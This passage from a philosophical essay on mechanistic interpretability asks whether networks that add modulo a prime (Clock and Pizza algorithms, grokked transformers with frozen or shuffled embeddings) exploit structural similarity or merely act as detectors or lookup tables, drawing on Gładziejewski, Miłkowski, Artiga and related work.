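For a network that adds, changing the target can only mean changing which facts about numbers count as correct. One way is to give the symbols new meanings, as in the earlier example where 4 and 6 traded places. Another is to keep their meanings and ask for a different operation. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not discuss arithmetic, so this extends their reply.

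In this example, the idealized Clock network adds modulo 7 at frequency 1, with scores of 10 · cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). All its weights stay the same while its answers are marked against four different operations. For each operation, the homomorphism measure H compares the network's total angle with the angle of the required answer.

| Operation that counts as correct | H | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
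| a + b | 1.00 | 0.05 | 100% |
| a + b + 1 | 0.62 | 3.81 | 0% |
| a × b | 0.09 | 9.15 | 12% |
| a − b | 0.00 | 10.05 | 14% |

The vehicle is the same in every row, so its structure alone cannot explain why the loss differs. Similarity can explain it, because the loss in this network is 10.05 − 10H for every operation. Accuracy follows H less closely. It is zero in the second row, even though H is fairly high, because every total misses the correct angle by only one step.

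This is what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would expect, but a network with no circles could produce the same results. It could store all 49 sums in a table and give each candidate the same score as the Clock network does. Its losses and accuracies would then match those above in every row. Its success would also depend on a fit with the target, but the fit would be between stored answers and correct answers, not between an arrangement of inner states and the structure of the numbers.

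### Embeddings reused for other operations

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) came close to changing the target in real networks. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 until the networks grokked. They then moved part of a trained network into a new one, froze that part and trained the rest on another operation.

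| Frozen part | Part trained from scratch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Attention, MLP and output weights | Addition and subtraction sped each other up, but neither exchanged embeddings successfully with multiplication |
| Attention and MLP | Embeddings and output weights | Addition and multiplication sped each other up, but layers from subtraction did not transfer even to subtraction |
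| Random embeddings | Attention, MLP and output weights | Networks still grokked elementary arithmetic |

The results for embeddings fit the structure of the operations. Subtraction can use the same circle as addition, but subtracts the second angle instead of adding it. Multiplication needs the numbers in a different order around the circle. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the powers run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before they repeat. If we place these six numbers 60° apart in that order, adding their angles multiplies the numbers. For example, 3 is at 60° and 2 is at 120°, which add to 180°, the angle of 6. On the circle for addition, adding the angles of 3 and 2 gives the angle of 5.

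Furuta and colleagues do not fully explain how their networks multiply, but they found that the embeddings for multiplication use all frequencies about equally. A circle in the order of the powers would show the same pattern, because it spreads its weight evenly over the ordinary frequencies.

More complicated expressions showed a similar pattern. Networks needed 50% of the possible questions to learn 2a + b from scratch, but only 30% with frozen embeddings from addition. With frozen embeddings from multiplication, they did not learn it. For ab + b, which equals (a + 1)b, embeddings from multiplication lowered the share needed from 50% to 40%, while those from addition prevented learning. Networks learned a³ + ab from scratch with 90% of the questions, but failed to learn it with any of the frozen parts.

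These experiments are still not the test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe, because the later layers learned the new task from scratch. The results therefore show how easily a network can learn to use an embedding, not how well a fixed mechanism works when the target changes.

Random embeddings succeed, but they also span far more dimensions than an addition embedding with only a few frequencies. In a network with 128 embedding dimensions, 97 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can rearrange them into any pattern, including circles. No linear map can turn the addition embedding into the order that multiplication needs, so multiplication may fail because the frozen embedding has too few dimensions. Random embeddings confined to equally few dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

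Exchanging the later layers between addition and multiplication is more promising. If the frozen layers from addition add angles, the new embeddings only have to arrange the numbers in the order of the powers. The same mechanism would then succeed at a new task because the vehicle had changed to fit the new target, which comes close to meeting the stability requirement. The fit would be imperfect, since the layers learned from 97 positions on the circle and multiplication has only 96 nonzero numbers to place. One could check this explanation by looking for the order of the powers in the new embeddings and by repeating the experiment with frozen layers from an untrained network. Subtraction's layers failed on subtraction itself, so a transfer can fail even when the structure fits.

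*Neural Representations Unobserved*, a critical paper on structural representations in the brain, describes a comparable experiment on rats. Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the brain area that registers touch. In some rats the connections followed that area's map of the body, and in others they did not. All the rats learned to tell infrared lights apart, but those whose connections followed the map learned faster. The experiment also changed which sensors supplied the neurons, so it did not vary the arrangement alone. Still, both studies suggest that an arrangement can affect how fast a system learns without affecting how well it eventually performs, so a test of exploitation has to keep the later processing fixed.

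### The thermostat

The detection explanation raises an older dispute about thermostats. As a room warms, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches the furnace off. The strip's shape corresponds to the temperature, and similar temperatures produce similar shapes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski discuss an objection by the philosopher Morgan, who argues that detectors like this one work in the same way as S-representations. If he is right, calling something an S-representation adds nothing to calling it a detector.

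They reply with a thought experiment. Suppose we alter the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. If the strip takes this shape only at 33 °C, and the shape still puts the furnace in the right state, the thermostat works as before. So the relations among the shapes play no part in the thermostat's success.

The thought experiment works only if the control mechanism responds to each of the strip's shapes separately, like a table with one entry per temperature. In a simple thermostat, the strip closes a contact whenever it bends less than a certain amount. If its shape at 33 °C resembled its shape at 17 °C, it would switch the furnace on in a hot room. This thermostat uses the order of the shapes, though not the exact distances between them.

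The same choice arises in networks. We could scramble the points on a circle and then change the later layers so that every pair of points led to the right answer again. In a network that stores a table, this would mean rearranging the entries. In a Clock network, we would have to replace the mechanism, because for most scrambled orders no rule for adding angles works.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

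Artiga reports that Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin all argue that detectors meet the usual definition of a structural representation. The difference between detectors and structural representations might be only a matter of degree, because the similarity can become coarser without obviously disappearing at any point. A thermometer with a mark for every degree preserves the order of temperatures, and one with a mark every ten degrees preserves it more coarsely. A warning light that comes on at 100 °C has just two states, one for lower temperatures and one for higher ones.

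A defender can say that the detectors in the thermostat example are not ordered in this way. But a critic can answer that this is the wrong relation to look at. We could instead say that three inner states of a network "add up" whenever its later layers turn the first two into the answer that the third stands for. Under this definition, the inner states of any accurate network match the numbers perfectly, even if the network looks up its answers in a table.

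That answer makes similarity another name for accuracy, so it can no longer explain accuracy. To avoid this, we have to specify the relation without referring to the network's answers. Angles on a circle meet this condition because we can measure them before the network answers anything, and adding them could give the wrong results.

Artiga thinks the two sides often talk past each other because they mean different things by "using a structure". He distinguishes five definitions, each adding a condition to the one before.

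| What the definition adds | Artiga's example | Networks that add |
|---|---|---|
| Each state matches its item | A cricket's bat detector | Any accurate network qualifies, including one with a table |
| The system also uses relations among states | Bees that link colours with food | Needs a test that disturbs only the relations |
| Some component responds to those relations | Brain cells that respond when other cells fire together | Neurons that carry only waves in a + b are suggestive |
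| The system performs different mathematical operations on the states | Insects that compare a remembered view with the present one | Clock networks multiply and add coordinates, but only to add numbers |
| The system uses the states off-line | Rats that plan routes with place cells | Doubtful for a network that only answers questions |

The critics are right under the first definition, because each state of a detector has to match a condition in the world, but the second definition excludes many detectors. The difference is therefore not only one of degree, because a system with any number of states may or may not depend on the relations among them.

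Artiga applies this point to neural networks. Several philosophers have argued that networks are useful because they resemble the domains they deal with. Artiga replies that these philosophers still have to show that a network does worse when the match between relations weakens and every other match stays the same. He leaves open that someone may show this. Ablating a circle does not show it, because ablation also removes the match between each point and its number.

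### Whether a circle is a single vehicle

*Neural Representations Unobserved* leans against counting detectors as structural representations, but it raises a different problem for circles. It accepts that an activation space, the set of all the responses a brain region can give, may resemble a set of targets. However, it requires the resemblance to hold between one vehicle and its target, as it does between a single map and a city. The parts of a vehicle must exist at the same time, but a brain region gives its different responses at different times.

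This objection applies to the helix in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark assembled the helix from the activations for 100 numbers, but at any one token the residual stream holds the point for only one number.

The objection is weaker for the weights of a small network. The embedding stores the vectors for all the numbers at once, although each question uses only one or two of them. The output weights are more plausibly a single vehicle in use, because for every question the network compares its total angle with the angles of all the candidate answers on the circle.

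*Neural Representations Unobserved* also rejects connections between neurons as structural representations, because each connection stores parts of many contents. This is less of a problem for an embedding, where each number has its own list of weights. Defenders can also follow Shea in allowing a structural representation to consist of several vehicles. The paper objects that a collection of responses is an abstract set and so cannot be part of a mechanism. That disagreement is about what to call a representation, and it leaves open the causal question of whether success depends on how the points relate to one another.

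### Shifted and shuffled embeddings

Shifting and shuffling the embeddings both change which point stands for which number but keep the same set of points. Unlike deletion, they keep the signal at full strength and give the later layers only familiar inputs.

The one-step shift described earlier made every answer too high by two without changing any of the distances around the circle. The shape of the input circle alone therefore cannot explain the drop, but a lookup table still could. If 5 and 4 receive the vectors of 6 and 5, a table returns its stored answer for 6 + 5, which is 4, instead of 2, the correct answer for 5 + 4.

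We can also shuffle the embeddings, so that 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 receive the vectors of 3, 0, 5, 1, 6, 2 and 4. Given 5 + 4, a Clock network then adds 2 and 6 and outputs 1. It gets only eight of the 49 questions right (16%), and H falls to 0.12. Because the shuffle changed only the order of the points, this might look like strong evidence that the network exploited the order of the numbers.

But we can predict the result without knowing how the network adds. Let π(a) be the number whose vector a receives. Any network that was accurate before the shuffle now answers

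π(a) + π(b) mod p.

A lookup table and a Pizza network both get the same eight questions right. A calculator that adds modulo 7 would too, if someone rearranged the labels on its number keys and left its display alone. The drop in accuracy follows from the rules of addition and the choice of shuffle, so it cannot show whether a network exploits structural similarity or stores the answers.

Renaming the answers would not repair most shuffles either. It works if, for example, each number a receives the vector of 3a, because the network then answers 3(a + b) and renaming makes every sum correct again. Of the 5,040 possible shuffles modulo 7, only 42 can be repaired this way. In the shuffle above, 5 + 4 and 3 + 1 both produce 1, although the correct answers are 2 and 4, so no new name for 1 could be right in both cases.

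Success after renaming therefore depends on whether the shuffle preserved the structure of addition. The similarity account seems to predict this, but the calculator would give the same results for all 5,040 shuffles. To tell a Clock network from a table, the experimenter needs points that have no entry in the table, such as those produced when phase steering turns both inputs by a fraction of a step.

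### Clock, Pizza and the relation that matters

Even if a network uses relations among points on a circle, more than one relation may work. A Clock network adds the two angles, while a Pizza network uses the midpoint between the two points. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the midpoints for 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both lie at about 231°, and 1 + 1 gives a point directly opposite, at about 51°. All three sums equal 2, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The Pizza network can therefore find the answer from the line without first adding the angles.

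Zhong and colleagues found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and attention strength vary. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Removing a circle disrupts both algorithms, but the pattern of errors after a smaller edit could distinguish them. Modulo 7, the Pizza network's midpoint is at a distance of 1 from the centre when the two numbers are equal but only 0.22 when they are three steps apart. Pushing the midpoint sideways by 0.2 would shift the total angle by about 23° for equal numbers, which is too little to change the answer, but by about 84° for numbers three steps apart, which is more than enough. In an ideal Clock network, the combined signal has the same strength for every pair, so an equal push should affect all pairs alike. Using several frequencies would weaken this contrast, because numbers that are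 far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. It compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves 2 after division by 3 and 3 after division by 5.

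The networks use an approximate version. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, the paper examines neurons with frequency 15. Four steps at this frequency make one full turn plus about 6°, so a neuron that responds strongly to a number a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. The neuron picks out something like a remainder class, although 59 has no exact ones because it is prime. Groups of neurons at different frequencies favour different sets of answers, and together they identify a single answer. The paper reports the same pattern in a Clock network.

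Whether this makes Clock and Pizza one algorithm depends on the level of description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They also say that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

One experiment compared six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. The experiment used 100 transformers made for each procedure and measured how well their internal representations matched across procedures, allowing for linear transformations. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. A similar comparison of Clock and Pizza networks might show that they are broadly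 similar without showing that they are the same in detail. The comparison would need to include the later layers, since the two kinds of network have similar embeddings.

The claim that a network exploits some structural similarity may not depend on which description is best, since total angles, midpoints and approximate remainder classes all depend on the way the circle preserves addition. The choice does matter for measuring similarity, because an edit can damage one relation more than another. For example, a Pizza network could lose accuracy on widely separated pairs while H stayed close to 1.

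### Endogenous control in a single pass

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish S-representations from detectors by where control comes from. In their account of off-line use, a mechanism transforms the representation, a larger system uses the result, and the result is useful to the extent that the transformation resembles what would happen in the target.

Each part has a counterpart in a single pass through a Clock network. The middle layers compute a third angle from two others, and the output layer uses it to choose an answer. The answer is correct if adding the angles matches adding the numbers.

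However, the inputs fix everything that follows. The network's answer also depends on what its weights contain, but dependence on internal structure is not enough for endogenous control, since a thermostat's response also depends on how its maker set it up.

Gładziejewski's account, which *Neural Representations Unobserved* uses, would require the vehicle to be able to guide action when the target is not causally affecting it. Arithmetic meets the causal part of this condition too easily, because numbers never cause anything, so it makes more sense to ask whether the symbols are affecting the vehicle. The vector for 4 enters the computation when the symbol 4 appears in the question, which is how a detector behaves.

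The vector is linked to the number indirectly, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow for indirect links in detectors. Their example is bacteria that respond to magnetic north, which normally leads them to oxygen-free water. The state for the answer is more plausibly independent, since the question 5 + 4 contains no symbol for 2, but the two symbols it does contain still determine that state.

The same account requires that a system can detect its representational errors. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that sufficiently complex systems can do this by noticing when their actions fail. A trained network that answers one sum and stops gets no such feedback. It did get feedback during training, but its weights are fixed during an ablation test.

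A language model has more freedom if it writes down intermediate results and uses them later, because its own output then partly controls what it does next. To add 47, 38 and 26, it might first write 85 and then add 26. If it wrote 75 by mistake, it might add 26 to that instead of returning to the original numbers, though it might also find the error by checking its work.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow S-representations to differ in how independent they are of their surroundings and how complex their operations are. A network that adds in a single pass could be a very simple case on a lenient reading, but on a stricter one it does not qualify, even if its success depends on structural similarity. Better evidence of off-line use would come from a model that combined number states without being prompted to add them, and then used the result in a later decision.
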